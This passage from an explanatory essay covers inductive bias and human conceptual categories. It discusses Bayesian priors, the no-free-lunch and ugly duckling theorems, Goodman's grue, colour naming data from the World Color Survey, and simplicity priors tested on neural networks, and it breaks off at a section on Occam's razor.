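# Inductive Bias and Human Conceptual Categories

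## What is an inductive bias, and what is a natural category?

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another when both fit the data equally well. The learner may be a child, a statistical procedure or a neural network (a program that adjusts many numerical weights until its outputs match its training examples). Each must judge new cases after seeing a limited number of others, which never fully determine how to judge the new ones. A natural category is a grouping that people readily learn, name and use for prediction, such as dogs or red things. A category can be well defined without being natural, and hardly anyone groups teapots with dogs born on a Tuesday.

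Machine learning, psychology and linguistics share the question of how inductive biases relate to natural categories. People's categories come at least partly from their inductive biases. Machines have biases too, but it is not obvious that these lead to the same categories, or that engineers should want them to.

### Hypotheses, priors and Bayes' rule

A hypothesis is a candidate rule that assigns a label to every possible input. The target function is the true rule, which the learner tries to recover from a sample of labelled inputs. Usually many hypotheses fit the sample but disagree on other inputs. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as any basis for choosing among generalisations other than their consistency with the training examples. He argued that a learner without bias could not generalise beyond those examples. Bias in this sense is therefore not a flaw. However,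 no single bias is best for every problem, and the no-free-lunch theorems formalise this limit.

Probability theory offers a way to write a bias down. The psychologist Thomas Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, treats it as a prior: a probability P(h) that the learner gives to each hypothesis h before seeing the data d. Bayes' rule then fixes what the learner should believe afterwards:

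P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

The left-hand side is the posterior probability of h. The likelihood, P(d | h), is the probability of the data if h is true. The denominator sums over all hypotheses h′ and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a learner sees the numbers 1 to 6, with the label "true" on 2, 4 and 6 and "false" on 1, 3 and 5. One hypothesis is "even". Another is "even up to 6, odd afterwards". Let "even" have a prior of 0.01 and the bent rule a prior of 0.0001, while other rules share the rest. Both rules get all six labels right, so both have a likelihood of 1, and the ratio of their posteriors is

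(1 × 0.01) / (1 × 0.0001) = 100.

The odds between the two rules were 100 to 1 before the learner saw any data, and they are the same after six observations. The rules disagree about 7, which is false under "even" and true under the bent rule. In choosing between them, the learner's guess about 7 depends only on the prior, and seeing the numbers 1 to 6 a thousand more times would not change that.

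A label for 7 would distinguish the two rules. If labels are always correct and 7 is labeled "true", the likelihood of "even" drops to zero and the bent rule survives. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the same label only cuts the odds for "even" from 100 to 1 to about 11 to 1, and it takes three such labels in a row to make the bent rule more probable. Evidence can therefore overcome a low prior, but not a prior of zero. This calculation does not justify choosing 0.01 as the prior for "even".

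A bias can also restrict which hypotheses the learner considers. Griffiths compares three procedures that fit curves to ten noisy points from a quadratic function. The first can use only straight lines, the second quadratics, and the third eighth-degree polynomials. The eighth-degree curve passes closest to the points but predicts new ones badly, because it follows the noise and changes with each new sample. The straight line is stable but has the wrong shape. With a hundred points, the quadratic and eighth-degree procedures differ little. So a well-chosen bias matters most when data are scarce, as they usually are for a child learning a word from a few examples.

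A middle course is to allow all the eighth-degree curves but give a higher prior to those with small coefficients. The learner then expects simple curves at first but can still end up with a complicated one. Griffiths also warns against assuming that a prior is innate. It reflects everything that makes a hypothesis plausible to the learner before seeing the data, including limits of memory and experience from other domains.

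### Where the bias of a neural network sits

Engineers seldom write down a prior for a neural network. Its preferences come from several design choices at once, and from its history.

The encoding of the input is one source of inductive bias. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, trained networks to learn rules about 16 objects that differed in colour, shape, size and pattern. Some networks received small pictures of the objects, and others received the same information as a string of four bits. After five labelled examples, a plain multilayer network classified 63.5% of cases correctly from pictures and 67.1% from bits.

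Architecture, the way a network's units connect, matters too. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so a pattern learned in one corner carries over to the others, and on the pictures this design reached 71.7%. Much smaller changes also have effects. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed only the activation functions of small language models, the simple curves that transform signals inside the network. Two curves, described by 128 numbers in total, were enough to carry a bias from one model to another. Curves tuned on mathematics questions made models worse than the standard design at ordinary text and computer code, while curves tuned on ordinary text did about as well as the standard design on mathematics. Curves tuned on text that the model read letter by letter did not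 transfer to other language datasets at all, so encoding and architecture interact. The models had at most 120 million parameters, and the effect may shrink in larger ones.

The training procedure also adds inductive biases through its measure of error and its method of adjusting weights. For instance, many engineers penalise large weights, which has the same effect as Griffiths's prior favouring small coefficients.

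Training data are another source of inductive bias, because what a model has already learned acts as a prior for later tasks. Bencomo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network with random starting weights needed roughly 20,000 examples to learn a new linguistic rule, while the same architecture needed 100 when its starting weights came from training on related rules. In their own object task, training on earlier rules raised every design to between 82% and 86% after five examples. The gap between the best and worst combination of design and encoding fell from ten percentage points to less than four, so earlier training had largely overridden the effect of architecture. However, all the architectures failed badly on tasks far from anything in that training.

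These experiments used meta-learning, which explicitly searches for starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly. Ordinary language model pretraining is not designed to do this, so the figure of 100 against 20,000 shows how strong a learned prior can be, not how strong it usually is. The result still complicates the idea that a language model has a single inductive bias. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so if one sorts things as people do, the reason may be its design or its training data.

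### Three senses of "natural"

People who call a category natural can mean different things. One meaning is that the category follows structure in the world. Samples of water share a boiling point, a density and many other properties for a common reason, so someone who has learned about one sample can predict the properties of another. Another meaning is that the category suits human perception. Which lights look alike depends on the viewer's eyes and brain, and the visible spectrum has no physical break between green and blue. Finally, a category may be natural because it serves communication and human purposes. Anyone who runs a shop or a church needs the category "Sunday", even though no instrument could detect which days are Sundays.

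Whether a machine can learn a category depends partly on why the category exists. If the category follows structure in the world, any capable learner with enough data might find it. If it rests on human perception, the learner needs to judge similarity much as people do. If it exists because people have a use for it, a learner that neither shares that use nor has access to human language will probably miss it.

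Researchers disagree about how many everyday categories belong under each heading. According to the view that philosophers and psychologists call cognitive priority, concepts come first and words are labels for them. In *Does vocabulary help structure the mind?*, the psychologists Lupyan and Zettersten defend the opposite view, linguistic priority, which says that many categories come from learning and using a language. Their easy examples are "game", "furniture" and "Sunday". "Tree" is a harder case because it looks like a plain botanical category, but trees are difficult to separate from shrubs. The US National Park Service definition they quote requires a height of over 20 feet and a trunk more than 2 inches thick at 4.5 feet above the ground. They accept that someone without the word would form some concept of trees, but doubt that it would be the same one.

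They also have experimental evidence. In Zettersten and Lupyan's *Finding categories through words*, 50 adults learned to sort three-coloured discs into two categories, and one colour on each disc always identified its category. Half saw colours that English speakers name consistently, such as blue and orange, and half saw colours that people struggle to name. The two sets were about equally easy to tell apart by a standard measure of colour difference. People with the nameable colours learned better, by about one standard deviation. Six further experiments with colours and shapes found an effect in the same direction. The effect was smallest, a little under half a standard deviation, when both groups of participants saw the same shapes, rotated for one group. This was also the tightest control, because rotation doesn't change a shape's geometry. Zettersten (2023) later found the advantage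 in children too, at roughly half its size in adults.

Some distinctions may be hard to name because they are hard to grasp, rather than the other way around. Lupyan and Zettersten concede that several of their findings, considered individually, cannot rule this out. But it is hard to explain the rotated shapes that way, or to explain why adults who had to repeat "a b c" aloud during a geometry task lost accuracy mainly on the items that are normally easy to name. The evidence supports the moderate claim that having a word makes a rule easier to think of and test. It does not show that people lack categories for which they have no word, and it mostly concerns categories with a clear rule, unlike "dog" or "chair".

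It also doesn't explain where the words came from. For colour words, Lupyan and Zettersten point to dyes and mass production. "Grab me the blue one" is useful only when objects differ in colour but are otherwise alike, which is rare in nature.

### Colour as the test case

For colour, researchers can measure the physical stimulus, human perception and vocabulary separately, and they have done so on a larger scale than in any other domain. The main material is a grid of 330 standard chips from the Munsell Color Company. It has 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each in the most saturated version available, plus ten neutral chips from black through grey to white.

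The World Color Survey used this grid to collect colour names from speakers of 110 unwritten languages. It began in 1976 to test Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's 1969 proposal that all languages draw their basic colour terms from a common stock of eleven categories. Their evidence came from speakers of 20 languages, often one per language, who all lived around San Francisco and knew English. Kay and Cook, in *World Color Survey*, describe how the survey tried to correct these weaknesses. Linguist-missionaries in the field showed each speaker the chips one at a time, in a fixed scrambled order, and asked for a short name. The speaker then pointed to the best example of each basic term on the whole palette. The languages belong to 45 families, and an average of 24 speakers per language took part, giving roughly 870,000 naming responses.

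The data have weaknesses. Fieldworkers tried to find people who spoke only one language and to get short colour names from them, but they didn't always succeed, and for a few languages the data cover only six speakers. The grid also shows each hue only at full strength, so it leaves out dull and pale versions of most hues. Still, the responses are online for anyone to reanalyse, and scholars have used them on both sides of the argument about why languages divide colour as they do.

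To compare categories across languages, one needs to know how far apart two colours are. The Munsell system puts colours in order but supplies no such distance, as Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, explain, so they converted the chips to CIELAB. This is a three-dimensional colour space that the International Commission on Illumination introduced in 1976 so that distance would approximate the difference people perceive. The current standard, ISO/CIE's *Colorimetry* (2019), starts from three numbers, X, Y and Z, which describe how a light affects a standard observer, and divides each by its value for a reference white (Xn, Yn, Zn):

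L* = 116 f(Y/Yn) − 16

a* = 500 [f(X/Xn) − f(Y/Yn)]

b* = 200 [f(Y/Yn) − f(Z/Zn)]

Here f is the cube root, except for very small values, where a straight line replaces it. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The cube root imitates the way vision compresses brightness. For example, a grey card that reflects only 18% of the light has an L* of about 50. The other two axes run from green to red (a*) and from blue to yellow (b*). The angle in the a*b* plane gives the hue, and the distance from the centre gives the saturation. The difference between two colours is the straight-line distance between them, √(ΔL*² + Δa*² + Δb*²).

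The standard describes the space as "approximately uniform", and later formulas such as CIEDE2000 match human judgements more closely. The space fits those judgements notably poorly among blues, so a finding about category shapes is somewhat suspect if it depends on small distances between blues.

Evidence about colour extends beyond the survey. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, chose colour for their study of language models because there are data on perception, naming and category learning, as well as an experiment in which people passed invented colour vocabularies from one learner to the next. They know of no other domain with comparable records of both naming across languages and transmission between learners. Colours are also easy to present to a model. They gave models the same 330 chips as numerical coordinates or, for models that accept images, as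 coloured squares.

Colour is convenient to study, but it is an unusually simple domain. Three numbers describe a colour chip, and everyone with normal vision starts from much the same perceptual space. Categories such as "furniture" and "Sunday" have no equivalent of the chip grid and no agreed measure of distance, so a learner that matches people on colour may still fail to match them on these categories.

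## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no inductive bias works best on every problem, in the sense that all learners do equally well on unseen cases when results are averaged uniformly over all target functions. David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, published the best-known version in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Loosely speaking, for any two learners A and B, there are as many targets on which A makes fewer errors as there are on which B does.

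### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem applies to a finite set of inputs and a finite set of labels. The learner sees a training set of labelled inputs and must then label the remaining inputs. Only mistakes on those remaining inputs count. Wolpert calls this off-training-set error and uses it to separate generalisation from memory. The measure of error must also give every guess the same score when averaged over all the labels that might be true, as counting mistakes does. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, states formally that the sum over all targets f of P(C | f, m) does not depend on the learner, where C is the off-training-set error and m is the size of the training set.

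With two labels, 0 and 1, and no noise, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose there are n inputs and the learner has seen m of them, which leaves u = n − m. The target must agree with the training set on the seen inputs but can take any values on the others, so 2^u targets fit the data. At any single unseen input, half of these targets have the label 1 and half have the label 0. Whichever label the learner predicts there, it is right for 2^(u−1) targets. Adding up over the u unseen inputs and dividing by the number of targets gives the average number of correct predictions:

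u × 2^(u−1) / 2^u = u/2

The result does not depend on the learner's predictions. It is the same for every training set, so it also holds for the average over all 2^n targets.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. Each of the eight kinds of bowl is either tasty (1) or not (0). Suppose a learner has tried five: three hot bowls, all tasty, and two cold ones, neither tasty. The remaining three bowls, one hot and two cold, can be labeled in eight ways. The table shows how many of the three different learners get right under each labeling. One learner always predicts 1, another predicts that hot bowls are tasty and cold ones are not, and another predicts the reverse.

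| True labels (hot, cold, cold) | Always 1 | Hot is tasty (1, 0, 0) | Reverse (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every column contains one 3, three 2s, three 1s and one 0, in a different order. Any other learner would get the same set of scores, because any three predictions are right about all three bowls in one completion, two bowls in three completions, one bowl in another three, and no bowls in one. The learner that noticed the link between heat and taste predicts every bowl correctly if the link continues, but gets at least one wrong in each of the other seven completions.

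Feedback after each guess does not change the result. In another of Sterkenburg and Grünwald's examples, a learner predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, and finds out before predicting again. Three mornings allow eight possible histories and 128 possible learners. Each learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one.

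"As many targets" needs a qualification, because wins and losses balance in total size, but not always in number. Suppose one input is unseen and its label could be red, green or blue. A learner that always predicts red is right for one target and wrong for two, while random guessing is right a third of the time on each. The learner therefore beats random guessing by two thirds on one target and loses by one third on each of the other two.

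The tie depends on both conditions on the measure of error. If the seen bowls counted too, a learner that memorised them would average 6.5 right out of eight, and one that contradicted all its data would average 1.5. The tie also fails if the measure penalises near misses less than larger errors. Suppose the labels are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the penalty is the square of the distance from the truth. Averaged over all possible labels, the penalty is 10 for always guessing 5 and 35 for always guessing 0.

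### A world of coin tosses

Averaging uniformly over target functions means assuming that each unseen label is an independent toss of a fair coin. For example, a new colour word could apply to any subset of the 330 chips in the World Color Survey, which allows 2^330 possible meanings, or about 2 × 10^99. Suppose someone has learned whether the word applies to 329 of the chips and has to guess about the last one, whose neighbours on the grid all have that name. Exactly two meanings fit the evidence, one that includes the last chip and one that excludes it, and a uniform average gives them the same weight. Nearly all of the 2^330 meanings look like random speckle on the grid, unlike the colour words of any known language.

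Critics noticed early that the theorems depend heavily on this assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who said the uniform distribution defines a random universe in which learning is impossible. It is unsurprising that all learners perform equally well in such a universe.

Wolpert answers that the uniform distribution is a mathematical tool, not a belief about the world. He points to a further theorem, which averages over all possible priors on targets instead of over targets. Learners tie under this average too, so pointing out that the real prior is not uniform does not by itself favour any of them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the new average still assumes uniformity, only now over priors instead of targets. The mathematics supports them, because a uniform average over all priors gives every target the same total weight, and so yields the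 same expected error as the original average. They also object that Wolpert puts the burden of proof on anyone who trusts a particular learner to show that the world suits it, but does not justify the equal weights behind his own claim that learners are equivalent.

They propose a weaker statement that needs no weights and so does not depend on the disputed average. For any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. In the oatmeal table, if the remaining hot bowl is bad and the cold ones are tasty, the learner that predicts hot bowls are tasty and cold ones are bad gets nothing right, and the learner that predicts the reverse gets everything right. The weaker statement is enough to show that no bias is safe in every situation.

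Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between learning methods. An engineer hides part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and keeps the method that best predicts the hidden part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the method that predicts it worst. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that, by the stronger theorem, the two procedures perform equally well under the uniform average. Anti-cross-validation does better in some cases. Suppose that all five bowls so far were tasty, and that the choice is between a method that predicts the more common label and one that predicts the rarer label. Cross-validation selects the first method and predicts that the last three bowls will be tasty. If all three are bad, anti-cross-validation gets every one right. Wolpert accepts that hardly any scientist would use anti-cross-validation. He concludes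 that scientists share an implicit prior in favour of methods that have passed such tests, and that nobody has managed to write this prior down.

Wolpert argues that the theorem is compatible with learning theory, the branch of mathematics that proves guarantees for learning methods. Suppose an engineer tests the rule "every bowl is tasty" on 20 bowls picked at random from a million kinds. If the rule were wrong about half of all bowls, it would pass all 20 tests only about once in a million attempts. He notes that such guarantees start from a fixed target, here the true labels of the bowls, and give the probability of the data. The engineer has the data and wants to know about the target, which requires a prior. If the labels are coin tosses, a rule that passes all 20 tests has passed by luck and is still wrong about roughly half of the remaining bowls.

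However, a small departure from the uniform prior changes the conclusion. Suppose "every bowl is tasty" has a prior of just 1%, and the hypothesis that the labels are coin tosses has the remaining 99%. After 20 tasty bowls, the odds in favour of the rule are over 10,000 to 1. The uniform prior gives so little weight to any regularity that no amount of evidence can establish one, so it is not a cautious middle position between priors that favour particular hypotheses.

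### How a learner's bias fits the world

The most useful part of this mathematics for comparing human and machine categories is a formula that holds for any prior. Consider one unseen input. Let P_learner(y) be the probability that the learner, after training, predicts the label y there. Let P_world(y) be the probability, given the same training data, that y is the true label. Then

expected error = 1 − Σ P_learner(y) × P_world(y)

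where the sum runs over all labels. The learner is right when its prediction and the true label coincide. It knows nothing about the true label beyond what the data reveal, so the probability that both are y is the product of the two probabilities. Adding these products gives the chance of being right.

The formula is a special case of a result that Wolpert proves for whole target functions. The sum is an inner product of two lists of numbers, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. One list describes only the learner and the other only the world, and Wolpert calls them "aligned" when they match well. If labels are assigned uniformly at random, each of the k possible labels has probability 1/k, and any learner's expected error is 1 − 1/k. That is 50% for two labels and about 91% for eleven colour words.

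The meaning of P_world is less clear for target functions than for single labels. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that learning problems come from any objective distribution. In colour naming, P_world can be interpreted without difficulty as the share of speakers who would use each word for a given chip.

A good fit does not mean that the learner should copy the world's probabilities. Suppose the true label is 1 with probability 0.9. A learner that also predicts 1 nine times out of ten, at random, has an expected error of

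1 − (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.18.

A learner that always predicts 1 errs only 10% of the time. In the formula, moving probability from a less likely label to the most likely one raises the sum, so the best strategy is to always predict the most likely label. If 60% of speakers call a chip green and 40% call it blue, always answering "green" is wrong 40% of the time, while answering at random in the same proportions as speakers is wrong 48% of the time.

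Copying becomes the best strategy under logarithmic loss, which engineers commonly use to train language models. Here the learner states a probability for each label, and its penalty is −log P_learner(y) for the label y that turns out to be true. If label 1 has probability 0.9 and the learner states q, its average penalty is

−0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, the average penalty is 0.47 bits for a learner that assigns a probability of 0.9 and 0.68 bits for one that assigns 0.99. A learner that assigns 1 receives an infinite penalty the first time it is wrong. So the choice of error measure affects whether a model can reduce its error by learning how speakers disagree about a chip, or only by learning which word is the most popular.

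Logarithmic loss is also not even-handed in Wolpert's sense. In a world of fair coin tosses, a learner that assigns each label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit per input, while one that assigns 0.9 to either label has an average loss of 1.74 bits. A learner can therefore do better than others in such a world by reporting its uncertainty, though it still cannot predict the next label.

### The ugly duckling theorem

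A learner that just puts similar things together still needs a special bias, at least if similarity means the number of properties that two things have in common. This follows from a theorem that Satosi Watanabe published in 1969. He named it after Hans Christian Andersen's story of the ugly duckling, because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

The simplest version equates a property with the class of things that have it. With n objects there are 2^n possible classes, including the empty one, since each object can be in or out. Any two objects are together in 2^(n−2) of these classes, because only the other n − 2 objects are free to vary.

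With a duckling D and two swans, S and T, there are eight classes: the empty class, {D}, {S}, {T}, {D, S}, {D, T}, {S, T} and {D, S, T}. The two swans are both in {S, T} and {D, S, T}, while the duckling and S are both in {D, S} and {D, S, T}. For every pair, two classes contain both members and four contain only one. Any two of the 330 colour chips share 2^328 classes, so by this measure a blue chip is no closer to the next blue than to a bright red.

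Watanabe's theorem connects directly to Wolpert's, because a class is a target function that assigns 1 to its members and 0 to everything else. Suppose a learner hears that the duckling belongs to some unknown class. Four of the eight classes contain the duckling, and two of those four also contain the swan S, so this one training example gives the learner no information about whether S belongs to the class. The same is true of T. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accordingly list Watanabe's theorem as a precursor of the no-free-lunch results.

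In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, the philosopher Ben Blumson breaks the argument into premises to decide which to reject. The premises are that any two distinct things satisfy the same number of possible predicates (descriptions such as "is white"), that every predicate corresponds to a property, and that resemblance depends only on how many properties things share and how many they do not. Together they imply that a raven resembles a writing desk as much as it resembles a magpie. Some biologists and philosophers have concluded that overall similarity makes no sense, which Blumson finds too drastic. He also argues that the popular remedy of recognising fewer properties often fails. On one influential theory that excludes "not" and "or" from genuine properties, he argues, each thing has at most one property, so all distinct things again resemble each other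 equally, to degree zero.

His own solution is to keep counting shared properties but to weight them by how natural or important they are. If the class {S, T} in the example above has a weight of 10 and every other class has a weight of 1, the two swans score 11 and the duckling scores 2 with either of them. This matches the common-sense judgment that the swans are more alike, but only because of the weights, which the theorem does not determine. The weights play the same role as a prior over hypotheses.

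For colour, researchers use distances in a perceptual space such as CIELAB instead of counting classes. A learner that receives CIELAB coordinates therefore starts with a human measure of similarity, and some of its agreement with human categories may come from that measure.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman reached a related conclusion using an invented word, "grue". *Counterfactuals and Grue* gives his original definition, under which a thing is grue if it is green and observed before a certain time t, or blue and not observed before t. Let t be the start of 2050. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but an emerald first observed in 2051 would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

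Broadview Press' *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (2011) uses a simpler variant in which a thing is grue if it is green before 2050 or blue from then on. An emerald would have to change colour to stay grue. Under the original definition nothing has to change colour, because the emeralds that turn up later would have been blue all along. Linguists also use "grue" for ordinary words in many languages that cover both green and blue. These words involve no date and are unrelated to Goodman's puzzle.

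Observing a million more green emeralds before 2050 would not change the odds between the two hypotheses, as with the bent rule about even numbers. Sterkenburg and Grünwald treat Goodman's riddle as a problem about what induction is, not only about whether it is justified. Even someone guaranteed that past patterns will continue would not know which patterns to continue.

Neither "green" nor "grue" is simpler except relative to a language. This is Goodman's reply to the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition contains a date, whereas "green" is simple. He uses a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. *The New Riddle of Induction* imagines a friend whose language has "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words and no word for green. An English speaker would have to tell this friend that a thing is green if it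 is grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t. This definition of "green" contains a date and has the same form as the English definition of "grue".

The same thing happens without dates. *Limitations*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook, describes objects by three yes-or-no features, x, y and z. In these terms, "an odd number of x, y and z are true" is a complicated rule. But three other features can describe the same objects: a is true when an odd number of x, y and z are true, b when exactly one of x and y is true, and c when exactly one of y and z is true. The complicated rule then becomes "a", and the old feature y becomes "an odd number of a, b and c are true". Each description determines the other, so switching between them loses no information and changes only which rules are short.

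A neural network's input encoding acts as a language here, which helps to explain why the same network can generalise differently from pictures and from strings of bits. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) proves a general theorem that covers both Goodman's emeralds and the ugly duckling. Anyone who prefers "green" because it is simpler must therefore defend a choice of language, and an appeal to evolution or past success needs its own defence.

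### Common misreadings

The theorems show that learning from data is impossible without some further assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare this with half of an argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. It is never a contradiction to suppose that a past pattern stops, so logic alone cannot show that it will continue. The theorems do not rule out learning altogether, since people and machines do learn. *Limitations* infers from this that the targets learners meet cannot all be equally likely.

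The theorems also do not make all learning methods equal in practice. Wolpert said so explicitly in 1996, and attributed the real-world success of some methods to the fact that real-world targets are not uniformly distributed. A blog post, *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), criticizes researchers for often citing the paper to support the slogan that no model can be the best at everything. The criticism is fair because the theorem is about averages, though Sterkenburg and Grünwald's weaker statement comes close to the slogan. Even their statement only covers the full range of possible targets, so one method could still be the best on every problem people care about if those problems share enough structure.

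The theorems also don't show that human categories, such as dogs and red things, are arbitrary choices among the 2^n classes. The proofs start by giving all classes equal weight, which leaves out anything that might make some classes better than others, so they can't be evidence that no such thing exists.

When the task is to predict how people use "green", the P_world in the error formula describes the speakers. A learner whose bias is similar to theirs will need fewer examples, whether or not the boundary between green and blue marks a division in nature. The same bias may not help with other targets. Malachite is green and azurite is blue, but both are copper minerals, so a learner looking for copper would do better to group them together.

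## If no bias is best everywhere, what could justify one?

The no-free-lunch theorems do not rule out a bias that suits the problems people actually meet. Some researchers argue that simple hypotheses deserve a higher prior on any problem. Others hold that a learning method needs to be justified only relative to the assumptions its user supplies. A further argument is that evolution and experience have kept the biases that worked.

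### Simplicity as description length

Kolmogorov complexity is a standard way to make "simple" precise. The complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints x in some fixed programming language. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, compare a string of one million 1s, which can be described in a few words, with the results of a million coin tosses, which would probably take about a million bits to describe. A target function has a complexity too, because its labels form a string once the inputs are put in a fixed order.

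Few strings are simple. There are fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs of at most n − k bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 2^(k−1) of all n-bit strings can be printed by a program at least k bits shorter than the string. For k = 11, that is fewer than one string in a thousand.

For example, the World Color Survey grid has 320 coloured chips, in 40 hues and eight levels of lightness. Stating for each chip whether a colour word covers it takes 320 bits. If the word covers a rectangular block of the grid, a range of hues and a range of lightness are enough to specify it. There are 56,196 such blocks, so specifying one takes about 16 bits.

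These lengths depend on the language of description, but only up to a limit. Let U and V be two general-purpose programming languages. Anyone can run a V program in U by first adding an interpreter, a U program that carries out V's instructions. The shortest U program for x is therefore no longer than the shortest V program plus the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction, so

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

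where c is the length of the longer interpreter and does not depend on x. This is the invariance theorem.

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff built a prior from the same idea. It gives a string x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution. Lattimore and Hutter defend this prior as a universal bias, because it favours problems with structure without favouring one kind of structure over another.

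Lattimore and Hutter also prove that learners no longer all perform equally well on average under a version of Solomonoff's prior. Suppose a problem has 2^n inputs and two labels, and the learner has seen all the inputs except k. If n is large enough, some learner has an expected error below one half on the remaining k. The proof uses the function that labels everything 1. Its program is so short that its prior stays above a fixed positive value however large n becomes. If a function gives 1 to every seen input but 0 to some of the last k, its program has to specify the exceptions, so its prior shrinks towards zero as n grows. A learner that has seen only 1s therefore does better than chance by predicting more 1s. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak", since the error may be only slightly below one half. Solomonoff's prior also can't be computed exactly.

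### Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

The prior matters in practice only if real learners have a similar preference and real problems reward it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, looked for evidence of both.

They used trained networks to compress the labels of datasets. If a model gives a label probability p, a standard coding method can store that label in about −log₂ p bits. With two equally common labels, a model that gives every correct label a probability of 90% reduces the storage for each from 1 bit to about 0.15. The total must also include the bits that describe the model, but these matter less as the dataset grows. Plain multilayer networks compressed the labels of most of the tabular datasets to well under the number of bits needed to list them. The counting argument above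 shows that random labels could almost never be compressed this much.

Next, they took convolutional networks, which engineers designed for images, and trained them on tables with no spatial structure, including data about advertising clicks and airline delays. Each entry in a row became one pixel. The networks still predicted new rows well. A guarantee based on compression accounted for most of this performance. If a program of K bits can describe the trained network, then with probability 1 − δ its error on new cases exceeds its error on n training cases by at most

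√[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

For example, a network that fits into 1,000 bits after training on 50,000 rows has a gap of at most 8.4 percentage points with 99% probability.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability the model assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that produces the sequence, and the largest version of GPT-3 assigned simple sequences higher probability than much smaller versions did.

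GPT-3 might have learned its preference for simple sequences from its training text, so the researchers also ran the older GPT-2 with random weights, before any training. Each model produced 100,000 sequences of 100 bits, and the researchers measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest pattern that generates it by repetition. Coin tosses averaged 98.36, untrained models about 98.0, and trained models between 46 and 61. With so many samples, the difference between untrained models and coin tosses is certainly real, but it is less than half a bit. On this test, nearly all of the preference for simple sequences came from training.

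Mingard and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about networks that classify. They use a Bayesian analysis to argue that deep networks generalise well because of a built-in bias towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity.

If one preference suits many problems, engineers need fewer specialised learners. Goldblum and colleagues combined a small image classifier with a large one and penalised reliance on the large one. On CIFAR-100, a fairly small set of images, the small model alone classified 75% correctly and the large one 48%. On the much bigger ImageNet, the small model scored 70% and the large one 81%. The combination came close to the better model on both, scoring 72% on CIFAR-100 and 81% on ImageNet. Goldblum and colleagues present several of their experiments as proofs of concept and accept that no mathematical proof could show that all real datasets are simple.

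### The choice of language

The main objection to simplicity is that the language of description is itself part of the bias. Goodman's puzzle about "grue" shows this with dates, and the same problem arises with hues. Suppose a second language numbers the 40 hues on the colour grid in a scrambled order. A block ten hues wide takes 16 bits to describe in the ordinary language but about 40 in the scrambled one, because its hues are scattered and have to be listed. The reverse is true of ten hues that are neighbours only in the scrambled order. If each extra bit halves the prior, the ordinary language makes the ordinary block more than ten million times as probable as the scattered one, and the scrambled language reverses that ratio.

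The invariance theorem still holds, because a table with the order of the hues translates between the two languages. But this table takes about 160 bits, half the number needed to list any category chip by chip. A constant of that size is negligible for a string of a billion bits, but not for someone learning a colour word from a handful of examples.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, defend Solomonoff's approach but concede that any prior can be presented as a simplicity bias, because one can always invent a code that gives the most probable hypotheses the shortest descriptions. They add that Solomonoff's prior can take any form on strings of a given length, depending on the choice of language.

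### Whether this is Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simple explanations. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that recent work on neural networks invokes the authority of this principle without justification.

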